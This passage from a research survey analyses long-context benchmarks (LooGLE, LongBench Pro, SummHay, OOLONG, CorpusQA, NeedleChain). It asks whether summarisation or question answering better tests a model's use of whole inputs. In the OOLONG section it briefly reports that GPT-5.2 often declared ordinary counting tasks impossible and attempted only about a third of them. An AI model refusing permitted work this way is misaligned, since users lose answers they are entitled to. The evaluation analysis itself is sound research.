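The short-dependency tasks are to answer 1,951 questions that GPT-3.5 wrote from single segments of Wikipedia articles, and to complete 2,880 fill-in-the-blank items about film and television scripts. The long-dependency tasks are to summarise 516 scientific papers, with the abstracts as reference summaries, and to answer 1,101 questions that students wrote about articles and scripts. The designers advised the students to choose questions whose first and last pieces of evidence were at least 5,000 words apart. A second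 student then answered each question without seeing the first student's answer, and sent about 18% of the questions back for revision.

| Model | Short-dependency questions | Long-dependency questions | Paper summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, 32,000-token window | 71.5 | 54.1 | 82.8 |
| GPT-3.5, 16,000-token window | 66.8 | 45.0 | 86.8 |
| GPT-4, 8,000-token window | 54.0 | 42.1 | 85.4 |

GPT-4 also judged the answers and summaries. The question scores are the percentage of answers it marked as equivalent to the correct one. The summary scores are ratings of quality, so the fact that they are higher doesn't mean that summarising is easier. All three models scored 12 to 22 points lower on long-dependency questions than on short-dependency ones, but they ranked in the same order on both. The order changed for summaries, where the version of GPT-4 with the longest context window came last.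 This is weak evidence that summarising tests a separate ability, because there were only three models and their summary scores were within four points of each other.

Li and colleagues got a more informative result by giving different amounts of text to one model, the version of GPT-4 with the longest context window. They cut the documents to fixed lengths, keeping the start and end of each.

| Input limit, in tokens | Long-dependency questions | Paper summaries |
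|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | 38.3 | 82.8 |
| 16,000 | 47.6 | 82.8 |
| 24,000 | 50.6 | 83.2 |
| 32,000 | 54.7 | 82.8 |

With the lowest limit, GPT-4 saw less than 40% of an average paper, but its summaries were rated as highly as when it saw the whole paper. The extra text raised its score on the questions by 16 points. Bai and colleagues' distinction would predict the reverse. LooGLE explains that a paper's introduction and conclusion already contain its main points. It also argues that summarisation is too simple to test whether a model understands how distant parts of a text depend on one another.

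That conclusion is reasonable for scientific abstracts but doesn't directly apply to GovReport, whose summaries draw more on the later parts of the document. The scores may also not reflect some losses. ROUGE-L was as flat as GPT-4's ratings, but in *HELMET* it didn't show most of the improvement with longer inputs.

Retrieval also worked better on short-dependency questions than on long-dependency ones. On short-dependency questions, a retrieval system built on an older OpenAI model scored 59.6, more than GPT-4 with the 8,000-token window. On long-dependency questions, that version of GPT-4 scored 42.1 when given the start and end of the document, but only 26.3 when given retrieved passages. A search for similar passages therefore doesn't find everything these questions need, which is supposed to be true of summaries as well.

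Long-dependency questions seem to cover more than one kind of task. GPT-4 with the longest window scored 64.4 on putting events in order and 37.4 on calculating something from figures in different places. That 27-point gap is larger than the 17-point gap between its scores on short- and long-dependency questions.

### Model rankings in LongBench

LongBench allows a similar comparison of rankings. The table averages the scores Bai and colleagues report for the three English datasets in each category.

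| Model | Single-document QA | Multi-document QA | Summarisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-Turbo-16k | 39.7 | 38.7 | 26.5 |
| ChatGLM2-6B-32k | 32.9 | 33.7 | 27.6 |
| LongChat-7B-32k | 28.7 | 20.6 | 26.6 |
| Vicuna-7B-16k | 28.0 | 18.6 | 26.0 |
| Llama2-7B-chat-4k | 24.9 | 22.5 | 24.6 |
| XGen-7B-8k | 24.6 | 20.4 | 24.7 |
| ChatGLM2-6B | 23.1 | 16.2 | 23.2 |
| InternLM-7B-8k | 17.4 | 20.2 | 16.1 |

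If $d_i$ is the difference between a model's ranks in two categories and $n$ is the number of models, the Spearman correlation is

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6 \sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

This gives an agreement of 0.90 between summarisation and single-document QA, 0.76 between the two kinds of QA, and 0.62 between summarisation and multi-document QA. The summarisation ranking is closest to the ranking for single-document QA, where one passage is most often enough. If summarisation measured a separate global ability, one would expect those two rankings to be the furthest apart.

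Eight models are too few to draw strong conclusions from the differences between these correlations. The summarisation ranking is also fragile, because seven of the eight models score within 4.5 points of one another on summarisation, whereas their scores span 17 points on single-document QA. LongChat, for example, ranks above GPT-3.5 on summarisation by a tenth of a point.

*Residual-Mass Accounting for Partial-KV Decoding* (2026) offers some evidence on the other side. In its experiments, two models attended only to a selected 0.5 to 4% of the input tokens. A second version added an estimate of what the remaining tokens would have contributed. The estimate raised ROUGE-L in 13 of 16 summarisation comparisons on GovReport and QMSum, while the question-answering results on HotpotQA and MuSiQue were mixed. This would make sense if summaries depend more on the bulk of the text and answers on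 a few tokens. But the average gain was only 0.6 points out of 100, and some restricted versions scored higher than the unrestricted models, so differences of this size may be noise.

### LongBench Pro

*LongBench Pro*, released in January 2026, has 1,500 items in English and Chinese, based on real documents such as news, laws, novels and tables. The items cover 25 tasks and six input lengths, from 8,000 to 256,000 tokens, with five items for each combination of task, language and length.

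The designers call 14 of the tasks full-context, because the evidence is in several distant parts of the document, and 11 partial-context, because the evidence is mainly in one place. They group the tasks into 11 categories, each of which contains both kinds. The table gives examples of both from QA and summarisation.

| Category | Full-context task | Partial-context task | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
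| QA | Combine evidence from several documents | Answer from one paragraph | Accuracy on multiple-choice questions |
| Summarisation | Summarise the whole text | Summarise one subtopic | Similarity of meaning and ROUGE-L |
| Retrieval and ranking | Find and sort items from the whole text | Find and sort items from a specified part | Quality of the ranking |
| Consistency checking | Find contradictions anywhere in the text | Find breaches of particular rules | F1 |

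Five models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, drafted the questions and answers, and people checked them. The checkers generally kept a question only if at least one of the five models got it wrong. The designers audited 300 items and found that 97.3% of the answers were fully correct.

The 46 models tested were all released in 2025 or earlier. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest overall score, 73.4 out of 100, followed by GPT-5 with 72.6 and Claude Sonnet 4 with 69.9. A long context window did not guarantee a good score. MiniMax-Text-01, which accepts four million tokens, scored 45.0, lower than many models with windows of 128,000 tokens did.

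In the designers' comparison by context requirement, mainstream models scored between 7.32 and 10.84 points lower on full-context tasks than on partial-context ones. Gemini's score fell by only 2.7 points between the shortest documents and the longest, which are 32 times as long. For the strongest model, at least, a task's context requirement seems to matter more than the document's length.

#### What the gap measures

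Differences in scoring explain little of the gap, because the two kinds of task use the same metric in ten of the eleven categories. The mix of tasks explains slightly more. Three categories (aggregation, consistency checking and numerical reasoning) contain two full-context tasks and one partial-context task, and models did worse than average in them. If models scored the same on full-context and partial-context tasks within each category, this imbalance would still produce a gap of about one point, based on the designers' approximate category averages.

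The labels are less certain. The designers specified that an answer to a full-context question should become inaccurate if any segment of the text is missing. Annotators checked this by reading the reasoning behind each question, which is weaker evidence than withholding text and scoring the result. One published full-context question concerns what the passengers on a coach reveal about a man called Alan Torrington, which sounds like a single scene in a novel.

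Results for one model, GLM-4.6, add to this doubt. When the designers limited its input to 120,000 tokens, it scored 38.7 on the 128,000-token items, which it saw almost whole, and 34.1 on the 256,000-token items, of which it saw less than half. If the 56% of items with a full-context label really depended on every part of the document, one would expect a larger drop. The items at the two lengths are different, however, and many give credit for partly correct answers. (With a limit of 190,000 tokens, the model's output became unstable and its score on the longest items fell to 2.6.)

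Even where the labels are right, a model can do worse on a global task without having any trouble relating distant passages. One example gives the model eight documents and asks what percentage of them uses each of three research methods. Suppose that a model classifies any single document correctly 95% of the time. The probability that it classifies all eight correctly is

$$0.95^8 \approx 0.66$$

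Each mistake is local, but the question adds the mistakes together.

The narrow range of the gap is also evidence against a separate ability. Let $P_i$ be model $i$'s score on partial-context tasks and $F_i$ its score on full-context tasks, with a gap of $g_i = P_i - F_i$. For two models $A$ and $B$,

$$F_A - F_B = (P_A - P_B) - (g_A - g_B)$$

Every model scores between 7.32 and 10.84 lower on full-context tasks than on partial-context tasks, so the gaps for any two models differ by at most 3.52. If one model leads another by more than that on partial-context tasks, it must also lead on full-context tasks, so the order can change only between models with closer scores.

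#### Retrieval and aggregation

The averages for some categories seem to show a clearer contrast between local and global tasks. Models averaged above 80 on retrieval and on ordering events, but only 57.72 on aggregation, which includes sorting documents into groups and counting words. The designers conclude that models can find information precisely but still struggle to combine it.

However, half of the items in the retrieval category are full-context tasks, such as finding every review with at least 50 votes and listing them in order. Even if models had scored 100 on the other half, they would have needed to average at least 60 on these for the category score to exceed 80. Some global tasks are therefore no harder than aggregation, and may be much easier. The same calculation applies to putting events in order, but that task is scored by the share of pairs in the right order, so a random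 order would get about 50.

#### Questions and summaries

QA and summarisation both averaged below 55. This doesn't mean that they are equally difficult, because the two scores have different scales. In QA, a model can get every answer right and score 100, while guessing among four options gives 25. For a summary, the designers compare the model's text with three references, take the best match on each measure, and average the two:

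$$\text{score} = 0.5 \cdot \max_i \text{SemSim}_i + 0.5 \cdot \max_i \text{ROUGE-L}_i$$

SemSim measures similarity of meaning. The complete paraphrase of the bridge report has a ROUGE-L score of at most 0.34, so even with a perfect SemSim score it could get no more than 67 out of 100 against its one reference. The designers count a summary as correct if it scores above 65. An average just below 55 could therefore be quite good, or come from fluent summaries that leave out a lot.

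LongBench Pro scores whole-text and query-focused summaries with the same formula, so comparing those scores would be a better test than comparing summarisation with QA. However, the paper discusses only the average for the two types of summary together. BART's results on QMSum suggest that a larger scope doesn't necessarily lower a ROUGE score. A comparison within LongBench Pro would also depend on how well each set of references matched the models' style, since models drafted the references too.

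Future scores on LongBench Pro should be read with some caution, because researchers have begun to train models on its items. In *GoLongRL*, Lv, Mei and colleagues (2026) assembled 22,965 training examples for long-context models. The 120 summarisation examples among them all come from LongBench Pro, which has exactly 120 summarisation items. The training rewards a model for a high ROUGE-L score on these examples. Xia and colleagues also turned LongBench Pro items into training examples, including a question about a 17,688-token product manual whose answer depends on two short passages. A model trained on such data could narrow the gap between partial and full tasks without getting better at using other long documents.

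### Separating length from general skill

The agreement between rankings may come largely from general skill, which also shows on short texts. Yang, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *100-LongBench*, try to remove this influence. They first measure a model's base ability, which is its average score $S$ on inputs of 2,000, 4,000 and 6,000 tokens. The LongScore at a longer length $l$ is the relative change from that base:

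$$\text{Base} = \frac{S_{2k} + S_{4k} + S_{6k}}{3}, \qquad \text{LongScore}_l = \frac{S_l - \text{Base}}{\text{Base}}$$

The benchmark has eight tasks, two each for finding planted statements, identifying or counting passages, QA and summarisation. To reach a chosen length, a program adds unrelated articles to the relevant ones and shuffles them. Yang and colleagues also remove questions that a model can answer without the text. The table gives results for eight models, with averages over lengths from 8,000 to 128,000 tokens.

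| Model | Base ability | Average on long inputs | Average LongScore |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-70B | 67.5 | 52.6 | −22.2% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 59.1 | 40.8 | −31.1% |
| Phi-3-medium | 57.4 | 43.3 | −24.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 57.4 | 39.8 | −30.7% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 51.2 | 34.8 | −32.1% |
| Phi-3-mini | 48.2 | 36.8 | −23.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 44.0 | 36.4 | −17.5% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 28.7 | 20.5 | −28.9% |

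Models rank in mostly the same order on the ordinary long-input score as on short inputs, with a Spearman correlation of about 0.90. LongScore's correlation with base ability is about −0.12. Llama-3.1-8B moves from sixth on the ordinary score to first on LongScore, and Qwen2.5-14B moves from third to seventh.

The same approach could show whether QA and summarisation differ in how models cope with long inputs, but only if one correlated the models' losses on the two tasks instead of their scores.

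LongScore can rank a less useful model above a more useful one. Llama-3.1-8B ranks first because its score falls by the smallest proportion, from a fairly low base, but Llama-3.1-70B still scores 16 points higher on long inputs. Yang and colleagues also warn that the measure becomes erratic when a model's base ability is very low.

The way the benchmark lengthens its summarisation inputs creates a larger problem. In the single-document task, the model has to summarise one specified article and ignore the others. In the multi-document task, it has to summarise a cluster of texts from MultiNews, which on average fills only about 2% of a 128,000-token input. As the input grows, the model has more text to search but no more to summarise, so a global task gradually turns into a local one.

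The score also ignores omissions. It resembles *HELMET*'s score but leaves out recall, so it measures only fluency and precision. A summary of the bridge report that stopped after two-thirds of the facts would get full marks. A lower score on longer inputs could mean that the model had summarised the wrong article or added irrelevant sentences, but not that it had left out part of the right one.

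## Tests of whole-input use with checkable answers

Several newer tests fix the correct content in advance, so scoring doesn't depend on a summary writer's choices or on a judge that reads the source. Some use documents written around chosen facts, and others use questions whose answers a program can calculate. Like summarisation, these tests are meant to require the whole input.

### Planting the points of a summary

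Laban, Fabbri and colleagues (2024), in *Summary of a Haystack*, kept the summary format and controlled the documents instead. Pratapa and Mitamura used the resulting benchmark, SummHay, when they found that retrieval beat the full input. SummHay has ten collections, five of news articles and five of conversations, each with about 100 documents and, by Laban and colleagues' count, 93,000 tokens.

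To create each collection, a language model starts from a topic, such as three students preparing for an exam, and lists subtopics, such as managing stress. For each subtopic, it then writes several specific points, called insights, which should mention a number, a date or a name. For example, one insight is that a student takes a five-minute break after every 25 minutes of study. An average collection has nine subtopics with about seven insights each. The model then writes the documents one at a time, each about 750 words long and containing a random selection of insights from different subtopics. Every insight appears in at least five documents, and Laban and colleagues know which ones.

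Finally, the model turns each subtopic into a query, such as what the students say about managing stress. The system under test answers with a list of points and cites the documents that support each one. The prompt specifies the number of points to write, which equals the number of insights on that subtopic.

A judge compares the list with the $n$ planted insights. Insight $i$ receives a coverage value $c_i$ of 1 if the list covers it fully, 0.5 if partly and 0 if not at all. For the insights it covers, $f_i$ is the F1 score of the citations. Then

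$$\text{coverage} = \frac{100}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} c_i, \qquad \text{joint score} = \frac{100}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} c_i f_i$$

The table shows one of Laban and colleagues' examples, with three insights about stress.

| Insight | Documents that contain it | Documents cited | $c_i$ | $f_i$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breaks after every 25 minutes | 8, 32, 79, 83, 95 | 79, 80 | 1 | 0.29 |
| A meditation app each morning | 11, 30, 46, 53, 79, 80 | 11, 46, 53, 54, 79 | 0.5 | 0.73 |
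| Breathing exercises before bed | 8, 32, 46, 53, 69, 91, 95 | none | 0 | – |

For the first insight, the system gives one of the five citations it should have given, and one incorrect citation. Coverage is 50, and the joint score is only 22.

SummHay used GPT-4o as the judge. Its coverage scores had a correlation of 0.72 with human scores, close to the 0.77 between one person's scores and another's. The test still needs a judge, but the judge only has to match short statements to a known list.

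Laban and colleagues gave each model either the full collection or a selection of at most 15,000 tokens, about 16 documents. They chose these documents at random, with a commercial retriever, or with their own record of which documents contained the most relevant insights. The table gives results for the three strongest models, all from 2024.

| | Coverage, random documents | Coverage, full collection | Coverage, most relevant documents | Joint, full collection | Joint, retriever | Joint, most relevant documents |
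|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 56.5 | 76.2 | 81.4 | 18.0 | 31.9 | 42.5 |
| GPT-4o | 54.0 | 66.1 | 76.6 | 11.4 | 30.8 | 43.4 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 53.0 | 70.0 | 67.6 | 37.8 | 36.0 | 44.6 |
| People | – | – | 74.5 | – | – | 56.1 |

The human scores come from two annotators who wrote ten summaries in two-hour sessions. They read only the relevant documents, so nobody knows how well a person would do with a full collection. The annotators covered fewer insights than Claude 3 Opus and GPT-4o did with the same documents, but they had a higher joint score because their citations were better.

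The coverage scores for random documents are surprisingly high, probably because of repetition, as in MultiNews. If an insight appears in exactly five of 100 documents, a model that reads 16 of them at random has about a 59% chance of seeing it. These three models covered 53 to 57% of insights. Only the citations require a model to find every document that mentions an insight, and the models did worst on them with the full collection. GPT-4o's joint score was 11.4 with the full collection, slightly lower than the 12.6 it got with random documents.

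Laban and colleagues chose summarisation partly because it requires judging which content matters most. Their test, SummHay, largely removes that requirement, because every insight on the subtopic belongs in the summary and counts equally, and the model is given their number. SummHay's joint score is a good measure of coverage of one subject. The task involves little integration, because the documents never refer to one another.

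### Classifying every item in a list

In *Oolong*, Bertsch, Pratapa and colleagues (2025) test models with short-answer questions instead of summaries. They agree that summarising uses the full input but object that summaries are long and subjective. In the synthetic half of their benchmark, OOLONG, the input is a long list of short texts, such as app reviews or text messages, each with a date and a user number. The questions depend on the category of each text, which the list doesn't state.

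Here is an invented list of six app reviews.

| Date | User | Review |
|---|---|---|
| 3 March | 41 | Works perfectly on my phone. |
| 9 March | 17 | Crashes whenever I open it. |
| 2 April | 41 | Stopped syncing after the update. |
| 11 April | 62 | So easy to learn! |
| 20 May | 17 | Two months on and it still won't load. |
| 3 June | 62 | Deleted all my settings. |

The simplest questions are about the whole list, such as how many of the reviews are negative (four). To answer, a model has to classify all six reviews and count the negative ones. Searching for the word "negative" would not help, because none of the reviews contains it. Other questions add a condition, such as which user wrote the largest number of negative reviews (user 17), or whether negative reviews are more common before or after 1 April (after).

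Bertsch and colleagues wanted each classification to be easy, so they removed texts that two modest models both got wrong. For questions with a number as the answer, a model that answers $\hat{y}$ when the correct number is $y$ scores

$$0.75^{\,|y - \hat{y}|}$$

An answer of three negative reviews would score 0.75, and an answer of two would score 0.56.

This rule becomes very strict as the list gets longer. A 128,000-token list holds about 2,500 app reviews, and a model that overlooked ten negative reviews would score 0.06 despite using more than 99% of the list. Other questions are much easier to get right without reading the whole list. If 60% of the reviews are negative, a random sample of 100 has a negative majority about 97% of the time, so a model could usually name the most common category after reading 4% of the list. An OOLONG score therefore doesn't measure the share of the input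 that a model used.

The other half of the benchmark uses transcripts of *Critical Role*, a show in which people play Dungeons & Dragons. Questions include how many times a character rolled the dice, and the answers come from statistics that fans compiled by hand. The table gives scores for both halves.

| Model | Synthetic, 8,000 tokens | Synthetic, 32,000 | Synthetic, 128,000 | Transcripts, 55,000 | Transcripts, 175,000 |
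|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 90.9 | 81.9 | 62.4 | 64.7 | 54.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 74.4 | 55.7 | 48.0 | 50.6 | 26.7 |
| GPT-5 | 85.6 | 76.1 | 46.4 | 58.7 | 36.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 88.1 | 56.8 | 25.1 | 60.0 | 47.1 |
| GPT-5.2 | 61.8 | 47.3 | 23.1 | 45.7 | 25.4 |

Classification errors explain little of the drop. When Bertsch and colleagues added the correct category to every text in the list, four models' scores rose by only 0.8 to 10.9 points. The models mainly had trouble finding the relevant items and adding them up, which is consistent with the low aggregation scores in *LongBench Pro*.

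Some of the failures don't show that the model overlooked part of the list, though they are still failures for a user. GPT-5.2 often responded that the task was impossible. With inputs of 256,000 tokens, it attempted 32% of the questions, compared with 83% for GPT-5, but it was right more often when it did answer. At the same length, Gemini 2.5 Pro gave no answer to 64% of the questions because it used up its output limit while reasoning.

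The synthetic half is still difficult for newer models when they read the input directly. Pham, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) report in *LongHarness Bench* that GPT-5.6 Sol scored 64% on 50 questions at 128,000 tokens. With so few questions, this is indistinguishable from Gemini 3 Pro's 62.4. *LCM* (2026) describes tests in which Claude Opus 4.6's score declined steeply beyond 65,000 tokens and fell below 20 on the longest inputs, which had up to a million tokens. *Trained Agentic Context Management* (October 2026) still describes the synthetic half as a test that frontier models have not saturated.

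Models do better with a harness, which is software that lets a model search its input, read it in parts or run code. GPT-5.6 Sol scored between 70 and 86% on the same 50 questions, depending on the harness. Claude Opus 4.6 averaged about 46 alone and 70 inside Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. *Recursive Agent Harnesses* (2026) reports GPT-5's scores on 199 questions with inputs of up to four million tokens. GPT-5 scored 59 with the full input, 64 with the recursive method of Zhang and colleagues, which lets a model call itself on parts of the text, and 72 with a coding agent.

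The gains are unsurprising, because a system can classify the texts one by one and then add up the results. Pham and colleagues criticise OOLONG for this. Bertsch and colleagues concede the point for the synthetic half, but reply that most people just upload a file and ask their question. In Xu and colleagues' terms, $\rho_{\text{task}}$ is 1 for a count, since the merger needs only one number from each chunk. The synthetic half of OOLONG therefore tests coverage thoroughly but requires no integration beyond arithmetic.

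The transcripts are harder to split because players discuss one event over many turns and sometimes revise it later. GPT-5 scored 16 to 18 points lower on one or two episodes when it had to search for passages than when it read the full transcripts.

### Questions about a whole collection

The items in OOLONG are short and contain almost nothing beyond what the questions need. *CorpusQA* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2026) instead uses long real documents, such as company reports and information about universities. A typical question is which universities have a graduation rate above 90% and fewer than 5,000 undergraduates. A harder one requires calculating the average graduation rate of all universities that admit less than half their applicants, then finding which of those universities exceed that average by more than 15 points.

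To find the answers, Lu and colleagues turned the documents into a table with one row for each company or university. Where the figures were not already structured, three language models extracted them several times, and the researchers kept only values on which a clear majority of the extractions agreed. Another model translated each question into a database query, which a program ran on the table. The systems under test received the documents without the table.

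Lu and colleagues say the resulting answers are guaranteed to be correct. People checked 2,000 of the extracted records and at first disagreed with 1 to 6% of them, but a second review found the models right every time. The check did not cover the database queries, so some answers could still be wrong.

The benchmark has 329 questions at each of four sizes. The table gives the accuracy of Gemini 2.5 Pro used in three ways. The memory agent works much like incremental summarisation, with notes of fixed length.

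| | 128,000 tokens | 1 million | 4 million | 10 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full input | 80.2% | 50.7% | too long | too long |
| Memory agent | 67.6% | 45.0% | 22.1% | 11.1% |
| Retrieval | 55.9% | 17.4% | 2.4% | 1.2% |

Retrieval did worst at every size, the opposite of Pratapa and Mitamura's result on SummHay. A SummHay query names a subtopic, and each insight appears in several documents, so a retriever can miss some of those documents without much harm. In CorpusQA, any university might belong in the answer, and its figures may appear in only one document. Retrieval still scored 56% at the smallest size, probably because there were few documents to miss. Each document has at least 10,240 tokens, so an average collection of that size contains at most nine.

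At four and ten million tokens, the retriever usually returned fewer passages than there were documents, so a correct answer was impossible. Those scores reflect the limit on retrieved text as much as the quality of the search. A system that searched each document separately for the required figures might do much better.

CorpusQA is a limited test of whole-input use because a system must visit every document but can ignore nearly everything in it. A question that compares two figures needs perhaps 50 words from a document of more than 7,000. That is less than 1% of the text, compared with the 5% estimated for a GovReport summary. Lu and colleagues' method of finding the answers shows that a system can look up the figures document by document and use a database for the rest.

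Given 90 minutes per question, a person answered 75% of a sample of 12 questions correctly at the smallest size, 50% at a million tokens and none at four million. Current models may well do better than Gemini 2.5 Pro. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) uses CorpusQA as one of its two tests of million-token inputs.

### Chains in which every statement counts

For OOLONG and CorpusQA, a system can process each item separately. *NeedleChain* (Moon and Lim, 2025) makes that impossible by linking the statements. One statement gives a person's pay, such as that Cairo received $1,600 last week. Each of the others relates one person's pay to another's, for instance that Ramon earns twice as much as Cairo, or that Nala earns the same as Ramon. The model must work out what the last person in the chain earned, which it can't do if it ignores any statement.

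Moon and Lim presented the statements in the order needed for the calculation, in reverse order, or in a mixed order. For comparison, they also gave models a list of unrelated salaries and asked for one of them, which is an ordinary needle-in-a-haystack test. The table gives the accuracy of Qwen3-32B, an open model from 2025.

| Statements | Approximate tokens | One salary from a list | Chain in order | Chain in mixed order | Chain in reverse |
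|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100 | 100% | 99.5% | 98.0% | 91.5% |
| 20 | 200 | 99.5% | 94.0% | 86.0% | 65.0% |
| 50 | 500 | 99.5% | 80.5% | 46.5% | 13.5% |
| 200 | 2,000 | 99.5% | 47.5% | 4.5% | 1.5% |

The model could find one salary among 200 almost every time but rarely followed a chain of 200 statements unless they were in order. These inputs are less than a fifth the length of an average GovReport document, so by this measure a model can have trouble using the whole of even a short input.

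For the chains in order, though, rare slips would explain most of the decline. If all steps are equally reliable, an accuracy of 80.5% with 50 statements means the model got each one right about 99.6% of the time ($0.805^{1/50} \approx 0.996$). Its accuracy with 200 statements should then be about 42%, compared with the actual 47.5%. The model was no less reliable per statement when the text was four times as long. In the other two orders, accuracy falls much faster than it would with a constant error rate. There the model has to jump around in the text, which is closer to what integration requires in a real document.

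Moon and Lim also sorted the errors by type. With 50 statements, most were mistakes in calculation. With more, models increasingly left statements out, especially when the statements were in mixed order. The omissions showed little relation to a statement's position in the text, but were most common in the middle of the chain of reasoning. The position bias that researchers find in ordinary documents may therefore depend partly on where a fact comes in an argument.

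Another version of the test shows that arithmetic errors can easily be mistaken for a failure to read. When Moon and Lim asked for the total of 20 unrelated salaries, GPT-4o was right only 5% of the time, but 73% of the time when it could write and run code, so it must have been able to find most of the salaries. Code did not help with the chains. On a chain of 50 in order, GPT-4o's accuracy was 76.5% without code and 74.0% with it.

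The models in the main experiment date from 2024 and 2025, and Moon and Lim could test reasoning models only on shorter chains, where accuracy fell less. Their results are weak evidence of how current models would perform.

In a newer test of integration by Pham and colleagues, a model receives 700 memos with 2,500 statements about people, objects and organisations, and has to find the 15 that contradict the rest. The contradictions appear only when memos are read together. For example, one memo says that Ms Lee teaches Algebra 101, another that she teaches on Monday at 9 a.m., and a third that the teacher of Algebra 101 works on Friday at 2 p.m. GPT-5.6 Sol found exactly the right 15 memos in 44% of cases when it read the memos directly, and in every case when it used a harness that let it work with files and code.

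### Whole-document questions without an answer key

*Mindscape-Aware Retrieval Augmented Generation for Improved Long Context Understanding* drew 300 questions from LongBench's summarisation data in an attempt to turn GovReport, QMSum and the Chinese meetings in VCSum into global QA. This would be a valuable addition because it uses the same documents as the summarisation task and changes only the form of the request. The paper describes each question as coming from source documents of more than 100,000 tokens and says this ensures that a model has to integrate global information.

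The length is hard to reconcile with the datasets. In LongBench, GovReport documents average 11,600 tokens and QMSum meetings average 14,200, so it would take eight or nine documents, or seven meetings, to reach 100,000. The researchers may have joined several documents, picked extreme cases or counted something other than tokens. Length alone would not make the questions global.

The questions also have no fixed answers. GPT-4o compared pairs of responses for comprehensiveness, diversity and helpfulness to the reader, and rated those from the researchers' own retriever higher on all three. This retriever searches with the help of a summary of the whole document, which GPT-4o wrote beforehand by hierarchical summarisation. Every system in the comparison answered from selected material, so the experiment is evidence that a summary can guide a search, but it doesn't establish that the questions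 need the whole document.

### Judging what matters

OOLONG and CorpusQA confirm that QA can be a global task. They also have an advantage over GovReport, because a model that misses relevant items will usually lose points however well it writes. But in all of these tests, the question determines which content is relevant, so none of them measures the kind of comparison a summary requires, which is deciding what to include.

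Asking how many of the auditor's findings concern staffing would turn the bridge report into a test of this kind. A model would have to check every chapter, and a program could mark the answer. But the answer would stay the same if the auditor added the sentence about the collapsed bridge, even though any good summary would have to mention the collapse.

A designer could make part of this judgement checkable. In a collection like SummHay's, some insights could appear in 30 documents and others in five, and the query could ask for the most common ones without describing them. The designer would know the correct ranking, and a model would have to use the whole collection to find it. That would test the prominence term $d_i$ in Peyrard's formula, but not whether a model recognises something important that takes up little space, such as the agency's refusal.
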